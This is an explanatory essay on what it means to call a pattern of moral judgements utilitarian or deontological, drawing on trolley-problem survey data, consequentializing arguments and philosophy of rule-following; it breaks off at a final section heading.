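# Attributing Ethical Theories to Patterns in Moral Judgement Data

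## What does it mean to call a pattern of moral judgements utilitarian?

An ethical theory is a general account of which acts are right and what makes them right. Utilitarianism, the best-known example, holds that one ought always to promote overall well-being, counting everyone's well-being equally. Philosophers developed such theories to work out what people should do, but psychologists and AI researchers now also use the theories' names to describe data. They present moral cases to people or machines, collect the verdicts (judgements that an act is permissible, required or wrong in a given case) and call the resulting pattern "utilitarian", "deontological" or "caring". Such a description can mean at least four things, and whether it is true depends on which one the researcher means.

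Much of the data comes from the trolley problem, which the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced in 1967 and later developed, respectively. In the Switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it to a side track where it will kill one. In the Footbridge case, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. Both are sacrificial dilemmas, cases in which harming one person would save several others. In Switch, the death is a side effect of saving the five, whereas in Footbridge the man's body is the means of saving them, and the bystander has to use personal force against him.

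In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) reported the answers of 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine, a website about the ethics of self-driving cars that also offered the classic trolley cases. The visitors saw Switch, Footbridge and an intermediate case called Loop, in which the side track leads back to the five people and the trolley spares them only because it hits the one person and stops. They answered the question "What should the man in blue do?" by choosing between two pictures. Averaged over countries, 81% said he should sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge, and the order was the same in all 42 countries.

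Researchers commonly call the 81% "utilitarian". *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2015) describes the convention of labelling any endorsement of the sacrifice utilitarian and any rejection of it non-utilitarian or deontological.

### Four claims

The most modest reading is a *claim of agreement*: the judgements match the theory's verdicts on the cases tested. One checks it by working out the verdicts and counting the mismatches. The judgements in Switch seem to match, because if the six lives are equally good and nothing else is at stake, diverting the trolley leaves more well-being than doing nothing. The same arithmetic holds on the footbridge, but support there drops to about half. Even in Switch the match is uncertain, because "should" leaves open whether the visitors thought diverting was required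 or merely allowed. *Switching Away from Utilitarianism* (Sheskin and Baumard, 2016) found that people consider maximising welfare acceptable in some circumstances but not required, and that they do not accept trades of equal welfare. The usual form of utilitarianism requires the larger total and permits either choice in an equal trade, such as one life for one life. Someone who would divert the trolley may therefore disagree with utilitarians about both whether diverting is required and whether an equal trade is permissible.

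Some researchers call a judgement utilitarian if it merely agrees with what utilitarianism recommends. Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018), in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*, use the word for judgements that favour the greater good, whatever the judge's motives or philosophical commitments. *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?* uses it in the same descriptive way and warns against reading dilemma decisions as reflections of philosophical values. This convention is legitimate, but it gives the word a much weaker meaning than most readers will assume. Agreement also does not single out one theory, because two theories can be extensionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same verdicts in every case.

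A *claim of form* is about a model of the judgements: a model with the theory's mathematical structure fits them. Take the simplest utilitarian-looking model of the trolley answers, in which the chance of choosing the sacrifice depends only on the net number of lives saved. Each case has five lives against one, so with a weight $w$ per life and some increasing function $f$, the model gives

$$P(\text{sacrifice}) = f(4w)$$

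for Switch, Loop and Footbridge alike. The observed averages were 81%, 72% and 51%, so lives alone cannot account for them. Now add a penalty $m$ for using a person as a means and a penalty $c$ for personal force. The three predictions become $f(4w)$, $f(4w-m)$ and $f(4w-m-c)$, and with the standard logistic curve for $f$ the averages yield $4w \approx 1.45$, $m \approx 0.51$ and $c \approx 0.90$. The fit is perfect and is worth nothing as evidence, since three free numbers can match any three averages that fall in this order. A claim of form is false if a model with a different structure predicts the judgements better, preferably judgements that played no part in the fitting. It is also fair to ask whether a model with those two penalties in it still has a utilitarian form.

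Someone who makes a *claim of guidance* holds that the considerations a theory names cause the judgements, in the role the theory gives them. For utilitarianism, this means that the judgements depend on how much well-being each option would bring. The claim is false if they come from something else, such as a weak aversion to hurting people, or if they shift with features that make no difference to total well-being. *Sidetracked by trolleys* cites evidence of such shifts, with the rate of "utilitarian" answers depending strongly on whether the people to be sacrificed or saved are foreigners or compatriots, strangers or family. Bartels (2008) concluded from a series of experiments that moral judgement draws on rules and emotional reactions as well as on assessments of good and bad consequences, which would make a count of lives one influence among several. The absence of conscious arithmetic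 is weak evidence against the claim, because most utilitarians offer their theory as a criterion of rightness (what makes acts right) and not as a decision procedure (a method for choosing).

*Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement*, a critique of brain research on trolley cases, mainly objects that a judgement can agree with utilitarianism without being guided by it. The paper argues that such agreement does not show that the person was aiming to maximise well-being even in that one situation, let alone that they believed the theory.

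A *claim of acceptance* is the claim that a person or group believes the theory to be true. It is false of anyone who rejects the theory or has never formed a view about it. Kahane and colleagues think it clear that few if any ordinary people explicitly endorse utilitarianism and follow it consistently. Professional philosophers do have views about it, which can be compared with their verdicts on particular cases. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a survey of 1,785 of them. On Switch, 1,101 (63.4% of those who answered) said that one ought to divert the trolley, while only 532 (30.6%) accepted or leaned toward consequentialism, the wider family to which utilitarianism belongs. So at least 569 of those who favoured diverting the trolley did not favour consequentialism. Conversely, only 382 said that one ought to push the man off the footbridge, so at least 150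 of those who favoured consequentialism, some of whom also favoured another theory, did not choose the option that saves more lives.

The theory people accept is still related to the verdicts they give. Conway and colleagues found that philosophers who identify as utilitarian or consequentialist were especially likely to endorse sacrifices. Knowing that someone accepts the theory helps predict their answer, although inferring the theory from the answer is much less reliable.

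### The parts of utilitarianism

So far utilitarianism has figured as a single thing to match or to believe. It is in fact a bundle. In its most common form, and leaving uncertainty aside, an act $a$ is right if and only if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(a) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(b) \quad \text{for every available alternative } b,$$

where $u_i(a)$ is the well-being of individual $i$ if the agent does $a$. Five separate commitments go into that line, and for each there are philosophers who reject it.

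| Part | What it claims | A view without it |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Only consequences bear on whether an act is right | A past promise counts in itself, whatever follows from breaking it |
| Welfarism | Only well-being makes one outcome better than another | Beauty and knowledge have value of their own |
| Impartiality | The same amount of well-being counts the same, whoever has it | One's own family, or the worst-off, count for more |
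| Aggregation | The value of an outcome is the sum of the well-being in it | No number of mild headaches outweighs a life |
| Maximisation | Only an act with the best available total is right | Any act that produces enough well-being is right |

*Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, treats the first four as the definition of the theory and maximisation as its most common formulation. Some utilitarians drop the sharp line between right and wrong and rank acts from better to worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* divides the classic theory of Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick more finely, into eleven claims, including the claim that pleasure is the only good. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a person can consistently hold some and deny others.

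Switch tests very little of utilitarianism. The six people are anonymous, so a respondent who would let five strangers die to save a sister gives the same answer as an impartial one. Only lives are at stake, so the case cannot distinguish welfarists from people who also value beauty or knowledge. Each person faces the same harm, so someone who denies that headaches can add up to a death may still prefer one death to five. The word "should" leaves unclear whether respondents are picking the best act or an acceptable one. The 81% all think, or at least answered as if they thought, that five deaths outweigh one when the one is a side effect. Footbridge tests consequentialism more directly because it changes how the outcome is brought about while keeping the outcome nearly the same. The average falls by 30 percentage points in that case.

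### The rival theories

Deontology takes duties and rights as basic. On this view, some acts are wrong even when they would bring about a better outcome, however many people benefit. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, held that one must act only on principles one could will as universal law, and must never treat a person merely as a means. Pushing the man off the footbridge looks like a clear violation. Diverting the trolley need not be one, because a deontologist can distinguish using someone's death from only foreseeing it. Many deontologists therefore share the majority verdict in Switch.

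Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, is based on character traits such as courage, honesty and justice, together with the practical wisdom to see what a situation calls for. Right action is roughly what a person with those traits would do, and there may be no formula for identifying it.

Contractualists start from what people can justify to one another. In the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each objection must come from a single individual, so small benefits to many people do not simply add up to a reason for imposing a large burden on one person.

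Care ethics is a family of views that ground morality in relationships, dependence and attention to particular people's needs. It began as a feminist criticism of ethics built on abstract principles. Compost Collective's *Moral Theories* (2025) recounts that Carol Gilligan objected to the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which ranked reasoning from universal principles highest. There is disagreement about what would count as evidence of care ethics in survey data.

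Talk of outcomes doesn't make a judgement utilitarian, nor does talk of rules make it deontological or talk of character make it virtue-ethical, because any plausible theory has something to say about all three. A utilitarian can condemn lying as firmly as Kant did, on the grounds that a general practice of honesty makes people better off. A consequentialist defines virtues as traits with good effects, a deontologist defines them as the traits of people who reliably do their duty, and a virtue ethicist doesn't define them by anything more basic. The theories differ in which of outcomes, rules and character they use to explain the others. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, raise this problem for ETHICS, a widely used test set for language models. They argue that its deontology items test whether a model can apply rules, an ability compatible with every theory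 the test set covers.

### Whose judgements?

A theory's name can describe an individual, the pooled answers of a population, or a learned decision rule. A learned decision rule is a function from the features of a case to a verdict, with parameters fitted to people's judgements. The four claims change depending on which of these the name describes.

All four make sense for an individual, and one can test them by asking the person about more cases, varying the details, and asking what they believe.

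Even agreement with a theory is ambiguous for a population. Awad and colleagues kept only visitors who answered all three cases, and 81%, 72% and 51% of them chose the sacrifice. These averages don't describe any one person's judgements. They imply that at least 30% chose the sacrifice in Switch and refused it in Footbridge, while between 32% and 51% chose it in both. The data also come from visitors to one website. Of the roughly 20,000 who filled in a survey about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had a college education. To say that a population accepts a theory might mean that most members hold it, or that the group has adopted it as a party adopts a platform, and percentages for three cases don't show either.

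The three-parameter formula above is a small learned decision rule and a pooled model, meaning that it treats many people's answers as if they came from a single judge. Agreement and form are easy to check, because one can run the rule on new cases and inspect its structure. Guidance is harder to check, because a fitted weight on "number of lives" may reflect some other feature that was correlated with it in the data. Acceptance does not obviously apply to three coefficients. It is less clear whether it applies to a language model, which can write paragraphs defending a theory.

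### Why the label matters

Calling the 81% of people who chose to divert the trolley "utilitarian" goes beyond the one case tested. It implies that they will also favour large donations to distant strangers, approve of a lie that does more good than harm, and give their compatriots no priority. Kahane and colleagues object to this extension. Someone who would sacrifice one person to save more has rejected or overruled one non-utilitarian rule, but may still hold extreme rules about lying, retribution or property. In an earlier study, they had found no correlation between "utilitarian" answers to sacrificial dilemmas and utilitarian views in cases about lying and respect for autonomy.

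The name also links the pattern to a philosophical tradition. *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* observes that the research it reviews refers repeatedly to Bentham, Mill and Kant, which makes a finding about button presses look like a finding about their dispute. Kahane and colleagues note that some researchers have gone further and argued that the psychological evidence should lead people to adopt a utilitarian approach to ethics. The 81% figure is purely descriptive, meaning that it is about how people do judge. The conclusion that one ought to divert the trolley is normative, since it is about how people ought to judge or act, and drawing it from the figure requires a further premise about why the majority's judgement should count.

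## Can verdicts alone show which theory lies behind them?

Suppose a researcher knows only a person's verdicts, with no explanations, stated beliefs, or measurements of how the person reached them. The verdicts may fail to identify a theory because they cover only a few cases, on which many theories agree. More cases help with that problem, but no number of verdicts can separate theories that are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same verdict in every possible case.

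### Four cases

Four theories can illustrate how much a few cases reveal about the theory behind a set of verdicts. Act utilitarianism requires the act that produces the most well-being. A cruder theory, "fewest deaths", requires the act that leads to the fewest deaths and, if several acts tie, permits any of them. The doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology, forbids harming someone as a means to a good end but permits causing the same harm as a side effect if the good is large enough. In 1930, the British philosopher W. D. Ross defended a pluralism of basic duties, such as keeping promises, helping people and not harming them, none of which always overrides the others.

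Ross left the weighing of duties to judgement, so his kind of pluralism needs stipulations before it yields verdicts. In the version used here, saving five people justifies harming one as a side effect but not using one as a means. A promise outweighs a small gain, and parents may put their own child before two strangers.

Two more cases join Switch and Footbridge. In Promise, breaking a promise would leave people slightly better off in total, even after counting the disappointment and the loss of trust. In Rescue, a parent can save either their own child or two strangers from drowning, and each of the three has the same amount of well-being at stake. An imaginary respondent, Mara, answers as common sense suggests. A cross means that a theory's verdict contradicts hers.

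| Act | Mara | Act utilitarianism | Fewest deaths | Double effect | Plural duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch: diverting the trolley | Permissible | Required | Required | Permissible | Permissible |
| Footbridge: pushing the man | Wrong | Required ✗ | Required ✗ | Wrong | Wrong |
| Promise: breaking it | Wrong | Required ✗ | Permissible ✗ | No verdict | Wrong |
| Rescue: saving one's own child | Permissible | Wrong ✗ | Wrong ✗ | No verdict | Permissible |

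Mara's verdict on Switch rules out none of the theories, since an act that is required is also permissible. Act utilitarianism and "fewest deaths" conflict with her verdicts on Footbridge, Promise and Rescue. The pluralism matches all four verdicts. Double effect is also consistent with them, but only because it covers harm that the agent causes and has no implications for Promise or Rescue. It is compatible with the pluralism and could be part of Mara's morality, but it can't be all of her morality.

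A second respondent, Ben, thinks it permissible to divert the trolley, push the man and break the promise, but wrong to save one's own child instead of the two strangers. His answer to Footbridge rules out double effect and the pluralism, but his four answers fit both act utilitarianism and "fewest deaths". These two theories differ about Promise. Act utilitarianism requires breaking the promise, whereas "fewest deaths" permits either choice because nobody dies. Ben said only that breaking it was permissible, so to distinguish the theories, the researcher would have to ask him whether keeping it is also permissible.

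In a case with two options, a theory without moral dilemmas can permit one, the other or both. Four cases therefore allow $3^4 = 81$ patterns of verdicts and can sort theories into at most 81 groups, which may be very large. The pluralism is itself a family of theories. If a parent may count their own child as $k$ strangers, Mara's answer shows only that her $k$ is at least 2, so she may draw the line at three strangers or at three hundred. Asking her about ten strangers would narrow the range for $k$, but would not show how large a gain must be to justify breaking a promise.

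The eliminations also depend on Mara accepting the cases as described. If she doubts that breaking the promise does more good than harm, her verdict doesn't contradict act utilitarianism. She could also reach her verdict in Rescue by comparing outcomes on a larger scale. A post on the blog Crooked Timber (2003) derives permission to favour one's own child from a choice between whole worlds. In its argument, someone who did not know what place they would occupy would prefer a world in which parents pay special attention to their children over one in which everyone maximises total happiness. This theory isn't act utilitarianism, but it does compare how good it would be to live in each world. So Mara's answer in Rescue counts against act utilitarianism, but not against every theory that evaluates outcomes.

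### A verdict for every case

Now suppose that Mara has given a verdict on every option in every possible situation. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, use the mathematics of choice theory to describe exactly what such a record would contain. A choice context $K$ is a situation in which an agent has to choose, and $[K]$ is the set of options available in it. A rightness function $R$ picks out the permissible ones:

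$$R(K) \subseteq [K].$$

In Switch, $[K]$ contains diverting the trolley and doing nothing. Act utilitarianism gives $R(K) = \{\text{divert}\}$, while the pluralism gives $R(K) = \{\text{divert}, \text{do nothing}\}$ if it treats diverting as optional. If $R(K)$ is empty, the agent is in a moral dilemma and can't avoid acting wrongly. The function $R$ is the theory's deontic content, meaning all of its verdicts but not its explanation of them.

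For the explanation, Dietrich and List add two parameters. One specifies which properties matter: $N(K)$ is the set of morally relevant properties in context $K$, and $N(x,K)$ contains those that option $x$ has. The other specifies how they matter, through a relation $\trianglerighteq$ between sets of properties, where $S \trianglerighteq S'$ means that $S$ outweighs or ties with $S'$. An option is permissible if its relevant properties outweigh or tie with those of every available option:

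$$R(K) = \{x \in [K] : N(x,K) \trianglerighteq N(y,K) \text{ for all } y \in [K]\}.$$

The relevant properties for utilitarianism all have the form "the total welfare is $w$", and a larger $w$ outweighs a smaller one. The properties for "fewest deaths" have the form "the number of deaths is $n$", and a smaller $n$ outweighs a larger one. A theory that prohibits killing adds the property "the option involves killing by the chooser" and ranks every set of properties that includes it below every set that doesn't.

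Many different pairs of parameters can produce the same rightness function. Dietrich and List show this with ethical egoism, the theory that each person should do what is best for themselves. In the version they call relativist, the property that matters changes with the context: Anna's welfare matters when Anna chooses, and Ben's when Ben chooses. In the version they call universalist, the same property matters for everyone, namely the chooser's own welfare. Both versions give the same verdicts. Dietrich and List also prove that any rightness function that their framework can represent has a universalist representation, so verdicts alone can never show that a person's morality is relativist in this sense.

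Theories that give the same verdicts can also differ in much more obvious ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* compares utilitarianism with a religious theory on which an act is right if it accords with God's will, and God, being perfectly good, wills people to maximise happiness. Both theories permit exactly the acts that maximise happiness. Kant's ethics would too, if we combined the claim that right acts are those that respect humanity with the assumption that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises happiness. Few Kantians would accept that assumption, but someone who did would give utilitarian verdicts for a Kantian reason. The same method works for any two theories, provided the features they regard as making acts right could coincide.

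These examples are artificial, but the philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that serious theories behave the same way. He defended a form of consequentialism on which people should follow the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them, and compared it with revised versions of Kant's ethics and Scanlon's contractualism. He concluded that the three theories largely agree about what to do, and that their defenders are climbing the same mountain from different sides. Parfit chose the versions he thought best, so his conclusion doesn't imply that act utilitarianism agrees with Kant about the footbridge. Many philosophers dispute that even the versions he chose converge. Dietrich and List note that their own point doesn't depend on Parfit's conclusion, since their framework shows that such agreement is possible.

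### Can any theory become consequentialist?

The equivalence philosophers have studied most closely is between consequentialism and other theories. To *consequentialise* a theory is to construct a form of consequentialism that yields the same verdicts. James Dreier gave the basic method in 1993, which is to take whatever the original theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right and make it relevant to how good the outcome is. If a theory forbids breaking promises, for example, its consequentialist version counts a broken promise as a bad outcome. Douglas Portmore's *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) argues that this method works for any plausible theory. For an absolute ban on lying, S. Andrew Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017) suggests that each agent assign infinite disvalue to their own lies.

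It matters whose promise is broken. Suppose Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises, but only by breaking one himself. Most people think he shouldn't. Yet if broken promises are equally bad whoever breaks them, two are worse than one, and Abe ought to break his. To get the ordinary verdict, the consequentialist has to let the ranking of outcomes vary with the agent, so that Abe ranks the outcome in which he keeps his promise higher than Bert or a bystander would. The ranking then no longer describes what would be best from everyone's point of view.

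Even so, there are verdicts that resist the recipe. Dietrich and List use an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest at a dinner party may choose a piece of cake, and it's impolite to take the biggest. If there are three pieces, either of the smaller ones is fine:

$$R(\{\text{big}, \text{medium}, \text{small}\}) = \{\text{medium}, \text{small}\}.$$

If someone else has already taken the big piece, the medium one is now the biggest, and only the small one is left for a polite guest:

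$$R(\{\text{medium}, \text{small}\}) = \{\text{small}\}.$$

No single ranking of the pieces can produce both verdicts. Medium and small are both permissible in the first choice only if they are tied at the top, but medium is wrong in the second only if small is strictly better.

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, works out where the limits are. He treats the options as possible worlds and defines consequentialism generously, so that any complete and consistent ranking of worlds will do as long as the right acts are always those with the top-ranked outcome. He then proves that a rightness function comes from such a ranking if and only if it meets three conditions:

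- *Agent neutrality*: the same set of outcomes gets the same verdicts whoever is choosing.
- *No moral dilemmas*: at least one option is always permissible.
- *Dominance*: if $x$ is right and $y$ is wrong in some choice, then $y$ is never right in any choice where $x$ is available.

The cake verdicts violate dominance. When the small and medium pieces are the only two, small is right and medium is wrong, but medium becomes right when the host adds a big one. Brown's example of a violation is a theory on which an outcome is good enough if it contains at least 80% of the well-being in every alternative. Suppose the available totals are 100, 80 and 120. The cut-off is 96, so 80 is wrong and 100 is right. If 60 replaces 120, the cut-off falls to 80, so 80 becomes right although 100 is still available. Abe's promise violates agent neutrality. Dreier and Portmore count theories with agent-relative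 rankings as consequentialist. Brown does not, arguing that there is then no single thing that everyone ought to maximise. But a ranking that varies only with the agent can't produce the cake verdicts, because the same guest makes both choices.

One can still save the ranking by describing the options differently. Let the guest choose between "medium, with big and small also on offer" and so on, instead of simply between pieces of cake. The two choices now contain five options in total and no option appears twice:

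| Redescribed option | Rank |
|---|---|
| Medium, when all three are on offer | Top |
| Small, when all three are on offer | Top |
| Small, when only medium and small are on offer | Top |
| Big, when all three are on offer | Bottom |
| Medium, when only medium and small are on offer | Bottom |

The ranking reproduces both verdicts, and Dietrich and List show that the same method works for every rightness function. But since each option occurs in only one situation, verdicts in different situations can't conflict, and the ranking only restates the verdicts in a different format. It also makes no predictions about new situations. If the host offers only the big and medium pieces, those are two new options, which the ranking doesn't include.

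A better explanation is that the only thing that matters is whether a piece is the biggest on offer, and that it's better if it isn't. Both of Sen's verdicts follow from this, as does a new verdict that the guest should take the medium piece when only the big and medium ones are available. This explanation could turn out to be false, unlike the ranking of redescribed options. But it isn't consequentialist in Dietrich and List's sense, because whether a piece is the biggest depends on what else is on the table as well as on the piece the guest takes.

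Dietrich and List's own framework has the same weakness if it allows arbitrary properties. With a property such as "being option $x$ in context $K$" for every option and context, it can represent any set of verdicts. They therefore say that one has to decide which properties are admissible before asking whether a set of verdicts has a representation. Researchers who fit models to moral judgements face the same choice when they decide which features of a case to include.

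### Does anything turn on the difference?

Portmore thinks two theories can be distinct even if they agree about every possible act. A moral theory is supposed to specify what makes acts right, and two theories can give different accounts of that while agreeing about which acts are right. In Abe's case, a consequentialist might claim that it's wrong for him to break his promise because he ought to prefer the outcome in which he keeps it. Ross reversed the explanation, holding that breaking a promise is bad because it is wrong. At most one of these explanations is correct, though the two theories' verdicts may be the same in every case.

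Dreier thinks little is at stake in the choice between a theory and its consequentialist counterpart. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his argument, the two are notational variants, like the same temperature given in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. His main reason is that people have no clear idea of a good outcome apart from their idea of what one ought to choose. If "the best outcome" means little more than "the outcome to choose", calling a right act the one with the best outcome doesn't explain anything.

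The philosopher Shyam Nair objects that people can rank outcomes in the same way and still reach different verdicts. The Encyclopedia illustrates this with a case from Frank Jackson. Wonderful things will happen if a man raises both arms, dreadful things if he raises only the left, and things will be fine if he raises only the right or neither. He can raise both, but if he raises the left, he won't in fact raise the right. Some philosophers say he shouldn't raise his left arm, because the result would be dreadful. Others say he should, because the best thing he can do is raise both arms, which includes raising the left. Both groups rank all the outcomes in the same way. So how verdicts depend on rankings is a substantive question, and "has the best outcome" can't just be another name for "ought to be done".

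Dreier's comparison seems right for rankings that someone has constructed from the verdicts. In the table of cake options, for example, nobody could know an option's rank without first knowing whether it was polite to take it. The comparison is much less convincing when the theories refer to things that can be identified independently of the verdicts. Someone who believes that acts are right because God wills them, and then becomes convinced that God wills cruelty, has to conclude that cruelty is right. A utilitarian who comes to believe the same thing about God doesn't have to change any moral view. Until then, the two may have given identical verdicts in every case, including imaginary ones. That difference matters a great deal to anyone trying to describe a particular person's morality.

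Dietrich and List compare the situation to a problem in the philosophy of science that W. V. Quine made famous: two scientific theories can predict the same observations yet postulate different unobservable things. Instrumentalists think a theory's purpose is to account for the observations, so they see little reason to care which theory is used, while scientific realists think at most one of them is true. Dreier's position resembles instrumentalism, and Dietrich and List argue that anyone who takes moral reasons seriously should side with the realists.

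The comparison is helpful, but it conflates two questions that are distinct in research on moral judgement. The first is which moral theory is correct, given the correct verdicts. The second is which theory describes Mara, given her verdicts. It's unclear what evidence beyond verdicts and general philosophical argument could help answer the first question. There is plenty of other evidence for the second, because Mara has a psychology. A researcher can change what she believes and see whether her verdicts change, or ask her why she gave them. Theories that agree in all their verdicts may therefore still differ as hypotheses about her, even though her verdicts alone can't distinguish them.

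### Which claims verdicts can support

Verdicts are the right evidence for a claim that someone agrees with a theory. Mara agrees with the pluralism in four cases out of four and with act utilitarianism in one, and establishing that requires no further theory about her mind. Extending the claim to untested cases is an ordinary prediction. It is more secure if the rival theories disagree about the tested cases, so one Footbridge case would support it more than a hundred versions of Switch, on which the theories agree.

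Verdicts are better at refuting claims about a theory's form than at confirming them. Sen's polite guest, who avoids taking the largest piece of cake, is a counterexample to every model that ranks the pieces, whatever numbers it assigns to them. But the refutation depends on what counts as an option, and a researcher can always avoid it by redescribing the options after seeing the answers. Dietrich and List find that, given a fixed list of admissible properties, verdicts can sometimes show that more than one property matters, or that the importance of one property depends on which others are present. Without such a list, almost nothing about form follows from verdicts. Verdicts also don't settle whether a model that adds up weights deserves to be called utilitarian.

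Claims that a theory guides someone's judgements also need evidence other than verdicts. In the blog post *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste. If the coffee always comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, a model in which only the colour of the cup matters predicts every choice correctly, though colour is not one of the person's reasons. Serving the coffee in a blue cup would expose the mistake, because colour and taste can vary independently. If two theories agree in every possible case, no verdict can distinguish them, so one has to look at what produces the verdicts. A mismatch between a theory and a person's verdicts is only weak evidence that the theory doesn't guide them, since someone who sincerely tries to maximise well-being may misjudge the consequences.

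Verdicts are weakest as evidence that a person accepts a theory. Even if Mara's answers matched the pluralism in every conceivable case, she could be a follower of Ross, a consequentialist with an elaborate ranking of outcomes, or someone who thinks God commands exactly the duties the pluralism lists. She might also never have considered what makes acts right.

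## What separates following a theory from merely agreeing with it?

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two Danish schools that teach English from different grammar books, one based on the Latin grammarians and the other on a modern, streamlined system. The two sets of rules are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they count exactly the same sentences as English, and all the boys end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* every boy's speech, which means only that they describe it accurately. But each grammar *guides* only the boys who learned it, because a grammar must help cause speech to guide it. Quine also thought that a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. By that standard, neither grammar guides native speakers of English, although both fit their speech, just as the law of falling bodies fits a stone.

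Most people who answer trolley questions are like the native speakers. They have never studied a moral theory and can't state one, so by Quine's standard no theory guides them. The linguist Noam Chomsky thought that between fitting and full guidance there were rules that speakers follow without being able to state them. Quine did not reject this outright, but he asked for evidence. If one of two equivalent grammars implicitly guides a speaker, it has to affect what the speaker would do in some way other than which sentences they accept.

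The American philosopher Saul Kripke described a sceptic who thinks no evidence could ever be enough. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), he considers someone who has never added numbers as large as 57, and defines a function called "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

All the person's past sums fit both plus and quus. They now work out 68 + 57 and answer 125. The sceptic asks what fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus all along, so that 5 would have been a mistake. Replying that they were disposed to say 125 doesn't help, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and a disposition doesn't show which answers are the mistakes. A moral version of quus might require maximising well-being when an act affects fewer than 57 people and doing nothing otherwise. This theory fits a handful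 of small-scale dilemmas as well as act utilitarianism does.

The sceptic's argument applies equally to addition and ethics, so it gives no special reason to doubt that people follow moral theories. Anyone who says that a child has learned to add assumes that some facts about the child make this true. The practical problem is to find the corresponding facts about someone who makes moral judgements.

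### A hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed an answer for language in 1981. His subject was tacit knowledge, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* explains as knowledge whose content the speaker can't think about or tell anyone. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) sets out Evans's example, a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to make a hundred sentences. One theory lists the meaning of each sentence separately. Another has 21 axioms: one for each name, one for each predicate, and one for putting them together. Each sentence has the same meaning under both theories.

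Evans thought the second theory could still be the right description of a particular speaker, if the speaker has twenty underlying states, one for each word, and two of these states together cause the response to each sentence. Such a speaker should understand new sentences made of familiar words. A speaker who stops understanding one sentence through illness or forgetfulness should also tend to stop understanding others that share a word with it. A speaker who had memorised the list would show neither pattern.

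Martin Davies, who developed Evans's account, saw that patterns of loss can mislead. The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) recounts his example of a speaker whose brain stores the list in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, fed by two types of nutrient. When a nutrient fails, the speaker loses a whole group of related sentences, as if they had forgotten a word, even though they only ever had the list. Davies therefore added a test of revision. If the speaker learns that they had one word wrong, the correction should spread to every sentence that contains it. The post expresses doubt that this is enough, because a sufficiently contrived mechanism might imitate revision too. That seems right in principle, but each further pattern the mechanism has to imitate makes it less plausible.

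Another objection, from Wright, is that the same evidence would support the plain list plus a note that a single brain state underlies all ten sentences containing a given word. Patterns of learning and loss show that the speaker's ability has parts, but they don't by themselves show that the parts concern meaning.

### Two judges

A moral version of the example needs ten wrongs, such as lying, theft and breaking a promise, and ten benefits, ranked from curing a headache up to saving a life. Each of the hundred cases asks whether one of the wrongs is permissible for the sake of one of the benefits. Paul has a sense of how serious each wrong is, $h_i$, and how large each benefit is, $b_j$. He judges the act permissible if and only if

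$$b_j > h_i,$$

so twenty numbers produce all his verdicts. Nina gives the same hundred verdicts, but she learned each of them by heart from a strict teacher.

An experimenter could tell them apart by adding an eleventh wrong, reading someone's diary. Both judges learn that it is wrong for the sixth-smallest benefit but permissible for the seventh. Paul can now work out the other eight verdicts, because the diary must fall between those two benefits on his scale. Nina has learned only two more verdicts and has to guess the rest. Next, the experimenter discusses a single case with both of them and persuades them that migraines are far more painful than they had thought. Paul should become more willing to permit other wrongs that would cure a migraine, whereas Nina may change her verdict on the case they discussed and keep the other nine. The experimenter would do best to record their first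 reactions, since Nina could notice the pattern during the experiment and start reasoning as Paul does.

These results would show that Paul's judgements have reusable parts. They wouldn't show that he is a utilitarian, because $h_i$ could measure the suffering that an act causes or how strongly his church condemns it. This is Wright's objection again, but in ethics an experimenter can test it by changing the well-being at stake while keeping the type of act the same. For example, the experimenter could tell Paul that the person who received the promise has forgotten it and nobody will be disappointed. If breaking the promise now seems harmless to him, his judgement probably depended on well-being. If breaking it seems as serious as before, his judgement depended on the promise itself.

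Even then, Paul might not accept utilitarianism. Evans denied that tacit knowledge is a kind of belief, and Wright illustrates the reason with a rat that has learned to avoid a poison. The rat can only avoid it, while a person who believes it is poisonous can also keep it away from their family or take small doses to build up immunity. Likewise, someone who believes utilitarianism can use it to criticise a government budget or to predict how a utilitarian friend will vote. If Paul's twenty numbers only produce verdicts, they can guide his judgements without amounting to a belief about what makes acts right.

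### Is the best predictor enough?

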